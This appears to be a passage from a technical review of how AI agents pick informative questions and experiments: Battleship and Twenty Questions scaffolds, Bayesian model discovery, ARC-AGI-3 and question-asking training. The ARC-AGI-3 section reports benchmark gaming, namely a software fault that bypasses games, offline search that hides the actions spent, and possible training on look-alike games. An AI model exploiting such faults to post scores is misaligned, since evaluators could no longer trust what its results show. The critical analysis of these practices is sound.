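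Their second reply goes too far in claiming that current agents with tools do not measurably improve a prediction from their observations. They cite Engländer and colleagues, who showed that agents leave useful files unopened, but that study did not measure predictions. An agent that works out which Nexioms switch on a machine can then predict what the machine will do, which it could not do at the start.

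The requirement that an agent keep what it has learned is also questionable. An agent could choose the best test at every step of the Nexiom puzzle, solve it, and still not meet the definition because it loses its knowledge when the conversation ends. That loss matters if the agent will face the same machine tomorrow, but it doesn't affect how well the agent investigated today. The requirement that separates investigation from varied guessing is that the agent choose actions for what they will reveal, and developers can build this in. Amayuelas and colleagues point to WorldLLM, a system that keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them as results arrive, and chooses actions where its predictions have been poor. A scaffold that calculates the expected information gain of each test would meet the same requirement by design.

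## Calculating the best question: Battleship and Twenty Questions

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) built a scaffold for a version of the board game Battleship. A language model suggests questions, and an ordinary program calculates the expected information gain of each to find the one expected to reveal the most.

### The rules

In Collaborative Battleship, two players work together to sink four ships, each two to five squares long, on an 8-by-8 board. The Captain sees only the squares that earlier shots have uncovered and, on each turn, either fires at a square or asks a question. The Spotter sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no. The Captain has at most 15 questions and 40 shots. Only shots affect the score, so the Captain can use all 15 questions without penalty.

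Grand and colleagues recruited 42 people, who played 126 games in pairs on 18 different boards. They then had three language models play as Captain on the same boards, 54 games for each version, with GPT-5 as the Spotter every time. The main score combines the share of shots that hit (P) with the share of ship squares found (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A Captain that finds every ship without a miss scores 1.

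### From a question to a number

There are about a billion legal boards, too many to run every question on, so the program draws a sample of them and gives each a weight. The language model proposes up to ten questions. A model then translates each question into a short Python function that takes a board and returns yes or no. The program runs the function on every sampled board and adds up the weights of those that return yes, which gives the probability p of a true "yes". The expected information gain is

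EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event and ε is the chance that the answer is wrong, which Grand and colleagues set at 0.1. The first term is the Captain's uncertainty about the answer it will hear, and the second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from mistakes. If half the boards give "yes", the question is worth 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, the highest possible value. If a quarter do, it is worth 0.412 bits. If all of them do, it is worth nothing.

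The program picks the question with the highest value. After getting the answer, it multiplies the weight of every board consistent with that answer by 0.9 and the weight of every other board by 0.1, then rescales the weights. A single wrong answer makes the true board less likely without ruling it out. For each square, the program adds up the weights of the boards that have a ship there, then fires at the square with the highest total.

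The Captain also has to decide whether to ask a question or shoot. It asks when the expected chance of hitting with the best shot after the answer, multiplied by 0.95, is higher than the chance with the best shot now. Suppose square A has the highest chance of holding a ship, at 50 per cent. A question is equally likely to get a yes, which would raise A to 70 per cent, or a no, which would lower A to 30 per cent but raise square B to 60 per cent. The best shot after the answer has an average chance of 65 per cent. Multiplying that by 0.95 gives about 62 per cent, which is higher than 50, so the Captain should ask.

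The paper's formula differs slightly and would not work as printed. It averages each square's chance of a hit over the two answers before picking a square. That average always equals the square's present chance (70 and 30 average to 50), so a Captain that followed the formula would never ask a question. The paper's Captains asked almost 15 questions a game, so their program presumably picks the best square for each answer and then averages, as in Good's proof.

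### Gains in answering, asking and winning

Grand and colleagues tested the Spotter's job separately, on 931 questions that people had asked during their games. When 15 models reasoned and wrote a program to find the answer instead of answering directly, their average accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points, from 70.5 to 85.2 per cent. People were right 92.5 per cent of the time. The 14.7 points is the average gain, although the paper's abstract gives it as the largest. GPT-4o-mini gained 30.3 points, while o3, which was already as accurate as people, lost 1.4.

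Models have the most trouble with questions that depend on earlier parts of the conversation. In one game, a player established that a horizontal ship remained and then asked, "is it in either row c or e?" The example program for this question checks only whether a horizontal ship remains, not whether it is in either row. Errors like this also distort the information gain, because it is calculated for a different question from the one the Captain asks.

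| Captain | Questions per game | Average EIG per question, bits | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.351 | 0.615 |
| Program that only shoots, with no language model | 0 | – | 0.614 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 14.9 | 0.242 | 0.367 |
| Llama-4-Scout, calculated questions | 14.8 | 0.469 | 0.393 |
| Llama-4-Scout, calculated shots | 14.3 | 0.266 | 0.685 |
| Llama-4-Scout, all three calculations | 15.0 | 0.490 | 0.764 |
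| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 0.296 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o, all three calculations | 15.0 | 0.513 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 0.470 | 0.716 |
| GPT-5, calculated questions and shots | 7.2 | 0.499 | 0.722 |

Choosing questions by calculation raised the average value of Llama-4-Scout's questions by 0.227 bits, to 88 per cent of the 0.531-bit ceiling, and cut the share that could reveal nothing from 18.5 to 0.2 per cent. The abstract pairs the 0.227-bit gain with a figure of 94.2 per cent of the ceiling, but that figure fits GPT-5, whose questions already averaged 0.470 bits and rose only to 0.499.

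Better questions alone hardly improved Llama-4-Scout's score, because the model could not turn the answers into good shots. Calculating the shots helped far more. Even the program that asked no questions and fired at the square most likely to contain a ship did as well as people. So a large part of the improvement comes from working out where ships can be, and the questions account for the rise from 0.614 to 0.764.

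With all three calculations, Llama-4-Scout's win rate rose from 8 to 82 per cent against people and from 0 to 67 per cent against GPT-5. Grand and colleagues compared separate games on the same board and gave the win to whoever sank the ships in fewer shots. The 54 games cost $1.44 with Llama-4-Scout, compared with $143.83 for GPT-5 playing unaided and $50.82 for GPT-4o with the calculations. These prices cover only the Captain and exclude GPT-5's answers to the Captain's questions.

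GPT-5 and the people probably stopped asking too soon. They asked only about eight questions a game, although players gain nothing by leaving questions unused, and the Captains with the highest scores used nearly all 15. Grand and colleagues instead take the low number as a sign that strong players get more out of each question. The researchers did not run GPT-5 with the rule for deciding when to ask, because of the expense, so it isn't clear how much better it would have done.

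They repeated the experiment with Guess Who?, in which the player must identify one of 100 characters with eight yes-or-no questions and a single guess. Eight perfect questions could distinguish 256 characters, so the limit leaves some room for error. Over 60 games, calculating the questions and the final guess raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 30.0 to 72.4 per cent and GPT-4o's from 61.7 to 90.0. Calculating only the questions raised GPT-4o's rate to 72.9 per cent, so better questions were useful in this game even when the model made the final guess without help.

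### When nobody can write the simulator

Both games have a complete list of possibilities that a program can sample from. In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing “Battleship”*, Gabriel Grand says that asking informative questions "depends on the ability to predict and simulate the world". Few real problems come with a simulator, so BED-LLM, the method that Choudhury and colleagues illustrated with the question about thrash metal, uses the language model's own beliefs instead.

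They tested it on Twenty Questions, in which the model has to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing, and nobody gives it a list of candidates. Each turn has five steps:

1. The model writes a varied list of at least 15 candidates, if it can think of that many. For each one, the scaffold asks the model how likely every earlier answer would be if that candidate were right. It drops the candidate if any answer has a probability below 0.2, and gives the survivors equal weight.
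2. The model proposes 15 questions that should split the candidates evenly.
3. For every pair of candidate and question, the scaffold reads off the probability that the model gives to each possible answer, and uses these to calculate the EIG. Questions like the one about thrash metal score close to zero.
4. The scaffold asks the question with the highest EIG.
5. It adds the answer to the history and carries over the candidates that still fit.

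BED-LLM relies on the model's probabilities for answers because those are easier to get right than a probability for one animal among thousands. Choudhury and colleagues also tried using the model's probabilities for the candidates themselves. That version did much worse, and with Qwen2.5-72B it took 41 hours to get through the 100 animals, compared with two and a half hours for BED-LLM.

| Method | Targets identified, average of six models and three sets of 100 targets, % |
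|---|---|
| The model simply asks a question | 30.3 |
| The model reasons before each question | 39.5 |
| The model picks from BED-LLM's candidate questions by its own judgement | 38.6 |
| BED-LLM without checking candidates against earlier answers | 26.8 |
| BED-LLM counting only how unpredictable the answer is | 57.6 |
| BED-LLM | 70.7 |

Choudhury and colleagues report an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model, though the results in the table imply 40.4. Most of the gain disappears if the model itself chooses the question it considers most informative from the same candidates. In these tests, the models could write good questions but could not reliably tell which were best.

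The calculation depends on the accuracy of the beliefs it starts from. Without the check against earlier answers, the method did worse than using no calculation. In one game, GPT-4o-mini listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks as candidates even though an earlier answer had established that the person was male. The scaffold caught both errors, but it uses the same model for the check. If the model has a wrong fact about the right answer, the scaffold will discard that answer, and the calculation won't reveal the mistake.

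The model must also generate the right answer as a candidate. BED-LLM identified 86 per cent of the animals on average but only 52 per cent of the things, a set that ranges from clothing to professions and mythical creatures. The wider range of possible targets may be one reason for the gap.

In most tests, a copy of the same model answered the questions, so the two would usually agree about the facts. The advantage persisted when a different model answered, and a smaller advantage remained when models had five questions to learn a simulated user's taste in films. But two language models probably share more beliefs with each other than either does with a person, so these tests may understate how often people's answers would lead the method to wrong conclusions.

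### Adding hypotheses along the way

BED-LLM replaces candidates that the answers have ruled out, but it does not give the model feedback on where its remaining hypotheses fit badly. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds this feedback for problems where the hypotheses are equations. In the paper's example, a drug slows an enzyme, either by competing with the molecule the enzyme acts on or by attaching to a different part of the enzyme. Both explanations can fit the first measurements equally well, but an experiment with a large amount of the molecule would distinguish them, because the two equations then predict different reaction rates.

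In their method, a language model first proposes 12 families of equations. A family is an equation whose constants are not yet set, so one family might cover all straight lines and another all curves that rise and level off. A numerical program then estimates the constants and calculates the evidence for each family. The evidence is how probable the family makes the observed data, averaged over the constants that were plausible before seeing the data. A family that fits the data with only a small share of those constants therefore has low evidence.

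The program then chooses the next experiment by its expected information gain, which has two parts. One is how much the result would reveal about which family is right. The other is how much it would reveal about the constants within each family, weighted by that family's probability. Measuring where a line and a curve diverge mainly helps identify the family, while measuring where a small change in a constant would have a large effect helps estimate the constants.

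After each result, the language model receives the evidence for every family and the residuals, which are the gaps between each family's predictions and the actual results. If the residuals of a straight line form a curve, for example, the model might propose a family of curves. It proposes three new families every round, and the program keeps at most 12. Every fifth round, the model can also request that the program reconsider up to two discarded families.

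Yuh and colleagues tested the method with Claude Opus 5.5 on four collections of simulated problems, covering enzyme reactions, ecological and statistical processes, forces, and altered laws of physics. They hid the variable names, and in all but the force problems they also withheld the task description, so that the model could not recall the right equation from a textbook. The method had the lowest final prediction error on all four collections. Its main rival, LLM-AutoSciLab, also has a model propose equations, but it runs experiments wherever the equations' predictions disagree. On three of the collections, Yuh and colleagues' method recovered the exact form of the true equation in some runs, while LLM-AutoSciLab never did. In one run, the initial list of candidates did not include the true family of equations, and the model proposed it after nine observations.

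A separate test compared the numerical program with the language model, Opus 5.5. In each of 217 runs, both had the same 20 observations and the same 12 families, including the true one. Predictions from the family with the most evidence had an error 4.7 times lower than those Opus 5.5 made directly from the data.

| Problems | Runs | Opus 5.5 picks the true family | The evidence picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
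| Enzyme reactions | 90 | 89 | 87 |
| Ecological and statistical processes | 27 | 5 | 17 |
| Forces | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| Altered laws of physics | 70 | 63 | 55 |
| All | 217 | 172 | 184 |

The evidence did better overall, but Opus 5.5 did better on the altered laws of physics and slightly better on the enzymes, so an agent might benefit from considering both. Because the researchers put the true family on the list, this test does not show how often the model would have proposed it on its own.

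Choosing experiments to maximise the full information gain also reduced error. In an earlier set of runs, it left half as much error as choosing at random on the enzyme problems, and less than a fifth as much on the ecological and statistical ones. Feedback to the model helped too. Of the four versions Yuh and colleagues compared, the one that gave the model neither the evidence nor the residuals had the highest final error.

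This only partly addresses misspecification, because the information gain still covers only the families on the list. Residuals would not reveal the shared storage in the directory example, since the files match just as the "copy" hypothesis predicts. The model might still propose "same storage" in its next round, but nothing in the result would point to it. All the tests were simulations in which a single fixed law generated the data, and a company's server is less orderly than that.

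### Whether the agent has learned anything

During a game of Battleship, the weights on the sampled boards record what the answers have revealed. The agent, which is the model and scaffold together, therefore learns about the board, but the language model itself does not change. Without the program, Llama-4-Scout would go back to asking questions worth 0.242 bits, no matter how many games it had played with help.

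For many purposes, such as getting an agent to check a directory before deleting it, it doesn't matter which component chose the check. It matters when the situation changes. Grand and colleagues wrote the program that samples legal boards, fixed the error rate at 0.1 and supplied the rule for deciding when to ask. If the ships could move between turns, every calculation would rest on a false assumption, and the scaffold would not help Llama-4-Scout detect this. BED-LLM and Bayesian Model Discovery leave more of the hypotheses to the model, which makes them useful for more problems but also more vulnerable to the model's mistakes.

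Grand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may already use strategies similar to the program's internally. Its unaided questions were as informative as those the program chose for Llama-4-Scout, and it hardly benefited from the scaffold. But on a different task, the much newer Opus 5.5 still made better predictions when a program fitted its equations. Fitting several constants to noisy data takes precise arithmetic, whereas a rough estimate is enough to judge whether a question splits the possibilities evenly.

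A scaffold also has to repeat its calculations on every turn. With Qwen2.5-72B, BED-LLM took more than five times as long as simple prompting to play through the animals. Developers can instead train the model to choose good questions without the scaffold. Kriz and colleagues report that this gives better results than calculating at run time and uses much less computing. A model trained this way would have learned in a stronger sense than one that relies on a scaffold, but the skill may still be narrow. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a model trained on the questions of a program that maximises EIG, and reports no clear transfer to tasks left out of the training.

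## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of original video games that the ARC Prize Foundation, founded by Mike Knoop and François Chollet, released in March 2026. An agent has to play each game to discover its rules and what counts as winning, whereas a Battleship Captain already knows both.

Each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo its last move or select a square. Nothing changes until it acts. The instructions tell it only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. A game has at least six levels. The first is deliberately easy, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players could rely only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity.

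Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

### One game, move by move

In the public game ls20, also known as Locksmith, the screen shows a small block in a maze, a framed box with a pattern inside it, a second pattern in the corner, and a bar. The game doesn't explain what any of them are for. A careful player might start experimenting by pressing each direction key once. The block moves and the bar shrinks, so the player learns that it controls the block and has a limited number of moves.

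The framed box looks like an exit, so the player moves the block there, but the block will not go in. This attempt to win was also an experiment, because it showed that reaching the box is not enough. The player then notices that the two patterns have the same shape but face different ways, and that one tile in the maze looks different from the rest. It moves the block onto that tile, and the pattern in the corner turns. This is the most informative move so far, because it suggests both what the tile does and what the box requires. The player turns the pattern until it matches the one in the box, goes back, and finishes the level. By then it is mostly carrying out a plan, although success also confirms its theory.

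Later levels add tiles that change the pattern's colour or shape, and objects that refill the bar. The player needs new experiments to learn what these do, but can still use what it knows about the controls.

Agents can rarely win by luck. The foundation calculated that random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries. It tolerates some lucky wins in opening levels, but it required every later level to remain unbeaten after up to a million moves of random play.

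### Paying for each move

The scoring compares the number of actions the agent took on each level, a, with a human baseline, h. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed that level. The score for a level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline to finish a level scores 25 per cent on that level, and an unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number so that later levels count for more, but it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

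Here is an example with five levels, the number that the foundation's own formula uses.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline, actions | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.17 and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 34 per cent. Even if it had matched the baseline on all four levels it completed, it would have scored only 10/15, or 67 per cent.

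This scoring penalises every exploratory move, though not the reasoning between moves, whereas AdaExploreBench did not penalise tests. On level 3, five extra actions reduced the score by more than a third. But the baseline includes the moves people made while working out the game, so an agent that explores as much as they did and then plays as well loses no points.

The baseline is demanding because it covers only people who completed a given level, and those who reach the last levels are probably better players than average. The foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, which leaves little room for trial and error.

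### From under 1 per cent to 100

The best frontier model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. An agent would get about that score if, out of 13 games, it finished only the first level of one five-level game, at human speed. Two newer models scored lower, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 at 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores rose quickly from July onwards.

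| Model | Released, 2026 | Standard set-up, % | Provider adapter, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results the foundation released on 4 December. Their higher scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the set-up. Its scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini match the adapter scores in Faisal's report, so its score for Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score too.

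The two set-ups differ in what the model retains. In the standard set-up, a model can carry written notes from one move to the next, but it loses its private reasoning after every action. The provider adapter uses the model developer's memory features to preserve the private reasoning and condense the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI had argued for this change in July. It reported that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing old context tripled the model's score, and pointed out that commercial developers adapt their software to each model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without such settings makes comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize now reports scores both with and without these settings.

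ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the effect on GPT-6 Astra was larger than that of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort (GPT-6 Astra) | Standard set-up, % | Provider adapter, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With the adapter, the model did very well at every level of reasoning effort. On the standard set-up, it did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard set-up preserves.

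These results suggest that much of the difficulty was remembering the purpose of earlier moves. If an agent forgets that it stepped on a tile to find out whether the pattern would turn, it may not know what to conclude when the pattern does turn. In the biochemical tasks, by contrast, removing the list of past results brought agents' exploration closer to their intentions. The adapter preserves the agent's reasoning as well as its results, which may be why more history helped here. It also makes the agent's conditions more like those of people, who remember why they made their last move.

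The set-up still matters when comparing scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. Those scores come from different set-ups. On the standard one, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

Some recent models still score low on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists Grok 4.7 at 10 per cent and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 6 per cent. An earlier version scored 3 per cent, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came third in AdaExploreBench, where the instructions described the possible kinds of rule.

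### How the successful models learned the games

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The foundation found that once a frontier model understood a game's mechanics, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected that even an AI system able to finish the games would need to explore more than people do.

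ARC Prize examined the notes that Astra kept while playing. The model invented a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained. In the game s5i5, for example, it listed the lengths of several moving parts and the coordinates of the controls that lengthen or rotate them. It wrote its plans as sequences of changes to those lengths.

In another set of runs, Astra could also write and execute code. For tu93, a maze game with guards, it started with a navigation program, added one for combat and another for the guards' patrols, and wrote a fourth to compare the predictions with what happened on the screen. For example, if a guard appeared in a corridor that the navigation program predicted would be empty, the mismatch would show that the program was incomplete.

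In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a scaffold that required models to write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against the moves made so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 per cent on the public games without the scaffold and 95 per cent with it. A combination of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99 per cent with the scaffold. These scores are somewhat generous because the researchers replayed any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better result.

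This evidence shows that the successful AI models built accurate models of the games, but not how much they learned from each move. ARC Prize did not separate Astra's exploratory moves from those that carried out a plan, or calculate what each one revealed. Astra may have needed few actions because it picked better experiments than people did, inferred more from each result, or planned shorter routes.

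### Winning by search

Some programs can win without working out the rules. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, May 2026) argues that simple strategies can solve all 25 public games. By Liew's count, ten games need only one blind action, eight need the same action repeated within a limit of 50 to 200 steps, and the other seven can be solved by similar methods. Liew also found a software fault, triggered by missing coordinates, that bypasses 18 games in one step.

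The count is hard to reconcile with the rules of the benchmark, because a game with six levels takes at least six actions to finish. A single action could complete it only by exploiting a fault. The fault may also explain some wins by Liew's agent. In the game ft09, the software logged an error just before the win in all four runs, though Liew acknowledges the cause is unconfirmed. Random play won none of the five games in the same test, including ft09, even with 200 actions. Liew's analysis is therefore better evidence that the public software has a fault than that some games need no exploration.

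Brute-force search is a more serious concern. Dries Smit won ARC Prize's preview round with a program that searched by trying actions that changed the screen. In an interview with Scarfe, Smit says this approach failed once the scoring counted actions, because the program could discover that a key had some effect but used far too many moves to find out which effects mattered.

A program can avoid this penalty by searching outside the scored game. Liew's entry in the 2026 competition tries sequences of actions offline, saves any that reach a solution, and then plays the saved sequence. It scored 30 per cent on the public leaderboard, even though entries could not use an outside language model. The score presumably counts only the moves in the finished plan, so the program can look efficient even after an exhaustive search. An agent can also search in its own simulation of a game, as Astra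 did with code, but it first has to learn the rules from moves that count towards its score.

The foundation also keeps most of the games hidden to prevent developers from storing solutions or fitting a scaffold to particular games. Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The foundation uses 55 to test frontier models and another 55 for its competition, and it designed both hidden sets to be harder than the public games and unlike them. A scaffold that works on one public game can fail on another. One raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of TR87, but the model still scored zero on BP35.

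### Recognising a game or investigating it

A developer can still train a model on thousands of games similar to the hidden ones. The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. While solving one of these puzzles, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code numbers for colours, although its instructions did not mention them. A model trained on enough similar games might recognise the mechanics of a hidden one and need few experiments.

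The researcher Guanghan Ning found signs of this with Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder reports. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on similar games, but the Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results do not rule out broader gains in reasoning.

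Opus 5 would score better on ARC-AGI-3 for its correct guess about the familiar puzzle, because skipping an experiment saves an action. That is sensible if the guess is reliable, but it means a low action count can come from either good experiments or a good prior. A prior can also mislead, as in the ligand experiment, where GPT-5.4 kept choosing a well-known chemical over a better one.

Pairs of games that look alike but follow different rules could distinguish players that investigate from those that rely on recognition. In a twin of Locksmith, the odd tile might open a wall instead of turning the pattern. A player that investigates would notice the difference when it first touched the tile and change its plan, while the other would keep trying to match the patterns. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the robustness of Astra's world models the key open question, and testing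 it on such pairs would be one way to measure that robustness.

ARC-AGI-3 does not test some skills that agents need elsewhere, so even a perfect score would not demonstrate them. The agent knows from the start that it must work out the rules, whereas in the AGNI tasks it had to notice that a familiar method no longer worked. The games are also deterministic, so the agent does not have to decide whether an odd result was noise. A bad experiment in a game can only waste moves or lose a life, whereas one elsewhere could delete a company's database. In one competition entry, a scaffold called forge had an optional setting that forced safe or reversible moves when the model was unsure, but ARC Prize reports that forge's highest-scoring run had all such options switched off.

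The scoring also doesn't penalize agents for how much they reason. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. An agent that reasons this much may need fewer experiments, which is useful when each action is slow or dangerous, but wasteful when a quick, harmless check would answer the question.

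## Training a model to choose informative questions

A model trained to ask informative questions can choose them without a scaffold that calculates each question's value. The training helps in novel situations only if the skill transfers, meaning that it improves performance on tasks left out of the training.

### Learning from records of experiments

Language models learn mostly from text, which includes many reports of experiments that other people ran. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that an agent can learn from such records how to experiment, then run its own experiments to find out what causes what in a situation nobody has recorded. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had argued that a system that only fits recorded data can learn correlations but cannot reason about actions and experiments. An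 agent that has learned how to experiment can get around this limit by collecting new data itself.

One study used small networks of five variables, A to E, in which some variables affected others. The connections were different in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effect on the others, and then used the results to make one chosen variable as high as possible. The researchers trained an agent to imitate records of the expert, without letting it act during training. D never affected E in these records, but in the test networks most of the influence on E came through D. The agent ran its own experiments, found the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its final actions were closer to the expert's than those chosen by simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

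In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to test exactly those five, even in combinations it had never seen. But with the variables already marked, it could follow a fixed routine of testing each one once. The experiment shows that a routine for experimenting can work on new causal structures, but it doesn't show that an agent can learn to pick the most informative test.

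Lampinen and colleagues also gave Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, four worked examples of a puzzle that required experimenting to find out whether an object's colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The examples covered two of these features, and the model could solve puzzles about the third only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

### Learning from the model's own best games

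Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model without an expert in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*. They had Llama-3.1-8B play ten kinds of game, including Twenty Questions, Battleship, Wordle and murder mysteries, usually 20 times per puzzle at a high randomness setting. They then trained it to prefer its quickest win on each puzzle to one of its worse attempts. Averaged over all ten kinds of game, its success rate rose by 47 per cent relative to the original rate.

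To test whether training transfers to new games, Tajwar and colleagues trained the model on nine kinds of game and tested it on the tenth. When the tenth was a bandit problem, in which the model had 20 tries to find the option with the highest average reward, training on the other nine raised its success rate from 42.25 to 62.25 per cent. On Mastermind, where the player must guess a secret code, the rate hardly changed. They warn that training may not transfer to some games and may even harm performance on them.

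The bandit result may overstate how much better the model became at exploring. A reply in the wrong format counts as a failure in that game and several others, so some of the gain may come from formatting answers correctly. The training also scores whole games rather than each question, so if the model asks one excellent question and four useless ones and still wins quickly, the training reinforces all five.

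### Rewarding each question

Kriz and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring every question separately. Their method, AR-BED, trains the small open model Gemma-4-E4B on Twenty Questions:

1. GPT-5 plays 250 games in which the target is one of 100 animals. The researchers cut these games off at various points to make 1,200 partial games.
2. Gemma reads a partial game, reasons about it and asks the next question. It does this eight times for each partial game.
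3. For every animal on a fixed list of 200, GPT-5 estimates how likely the answer to the question would be "yes", "no" or "maybe".
4. A program weights the animals by how well they fit the earlier answers and calculates the question's expected information gain, which is the reward.
5. GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that Singh and colleagues used, reinforces the reasoning and the question in the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

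After training, Gemma plays without the list, the program or GPT-5's estimates.

Suppose the list contains only a zebra, a giraffe, a wolf, an otter and an eagle, and an earlier answer showed that the target is a mammal. The eagle's weight falls to 0, and the other four animals each have a weight of 1/4. The table shows the reward for four possible questions and the information each would actually provide if the target were the wolf or the zebra.

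| Next question | Chance of "yes" | Expected gain, bits | Gain if it is the wolf, bits | Gain if it is the zebra, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it eat meat? | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is it a wolf? | 1/4 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Is it cute? | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is it a mammal? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain in a single game is

log₂ [P(answer | target) / P(answer | earlier answers)]

If the target is the wolf, the answer to "Is it a wolf?" is certain to be "yes". That answer had a probability of 1/4 beforehand, so the gain is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For any other target, the answer is certain to be "no", which had a probability of 3/4, so the gain is 0.42 bits. The expected gain is therefore 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.42 = 0.81 bits. "Is it cute?" gains 0 bits because, in this example, GPT-5 assigns equal probability to "yes" and "no" for every animal.

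### Why the expected gain is steadier

A program could instead reward the gain from the actual game, which requires less calculation. But all eight attempts continue the same game, with the same hidden animal. If that animal is the wolf, a lucky guess worth 2 bits will earn a higher reward than the question about meat, which is better on average. This effect averages out over enough games, but until then it adds noise to the training. The expected gain ranks the question about meat first whatever the hidden animal is.

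Kriz and colleagues trained one model with each reward. The model trained on expected gain solved 43.3 per cent of its games with new animals, compared with 34.0 per cent for the one trained on actual gain. The expected-gain model also asked more informative questions, at 0.48 bits each compared with 0.42. It did better on plants and countries too, but worse on celebrities, solving 17.3 per cent compared with 23.3 per cent.

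These results are less decisive than they look. Each percentage comes from 150 games, so the gap on animals is 14 games, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind. The rewards also differed in more than noise. Only 100 of the 200 listed animals were targets during training, which can bias the actual gain. For example, if a quarter of the listed animals had stripes but half the targets did, asking about stripes would gain 1.21 bits on average in training games, although its expected gain over the whole list would be 0.81 bits.

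### New categories and rival methods

The "new" animals were never targets in training, but they were on the list of 200 that determined the rewards. Plants, celebrities and countries are therefore a better test of whether the skill extends to unfamiliar material. Kriz and colleagues compared AR-BED with the untrained model and with a version trained to ask questions without reasoning first, and tested each of these two baselines with reasoning on and off. AR-BED had the highest solve rate in all four categories.

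Reasoning seems to matter for this. The version trained without it improved on animals, celebrities and countries, but did worse than the untrained model on plants. However, switching reasoning on in the untrained model lowered its solve rate in every category.

AR-BED also solved more games than BED-LLM, the scaffold that calculates each question's value from the model's own beliefs. A game took 38.9 seconds with AR-BED and 2,376 with BED-LLM. BED-LLM gave only modest gains here, whereas Choudhury and colleagues had found that it more than doubled the success of several larger models. Kriz and colleagues suggest that Gemma's own beliefs are too inaccurate to guide the calculation. AR-BED learned from GPT-5's estimates, so part of its advantage probably comes from GPT-5's knowledge of animals. Running BED-LLM with GPT-5's estimates would show how much.

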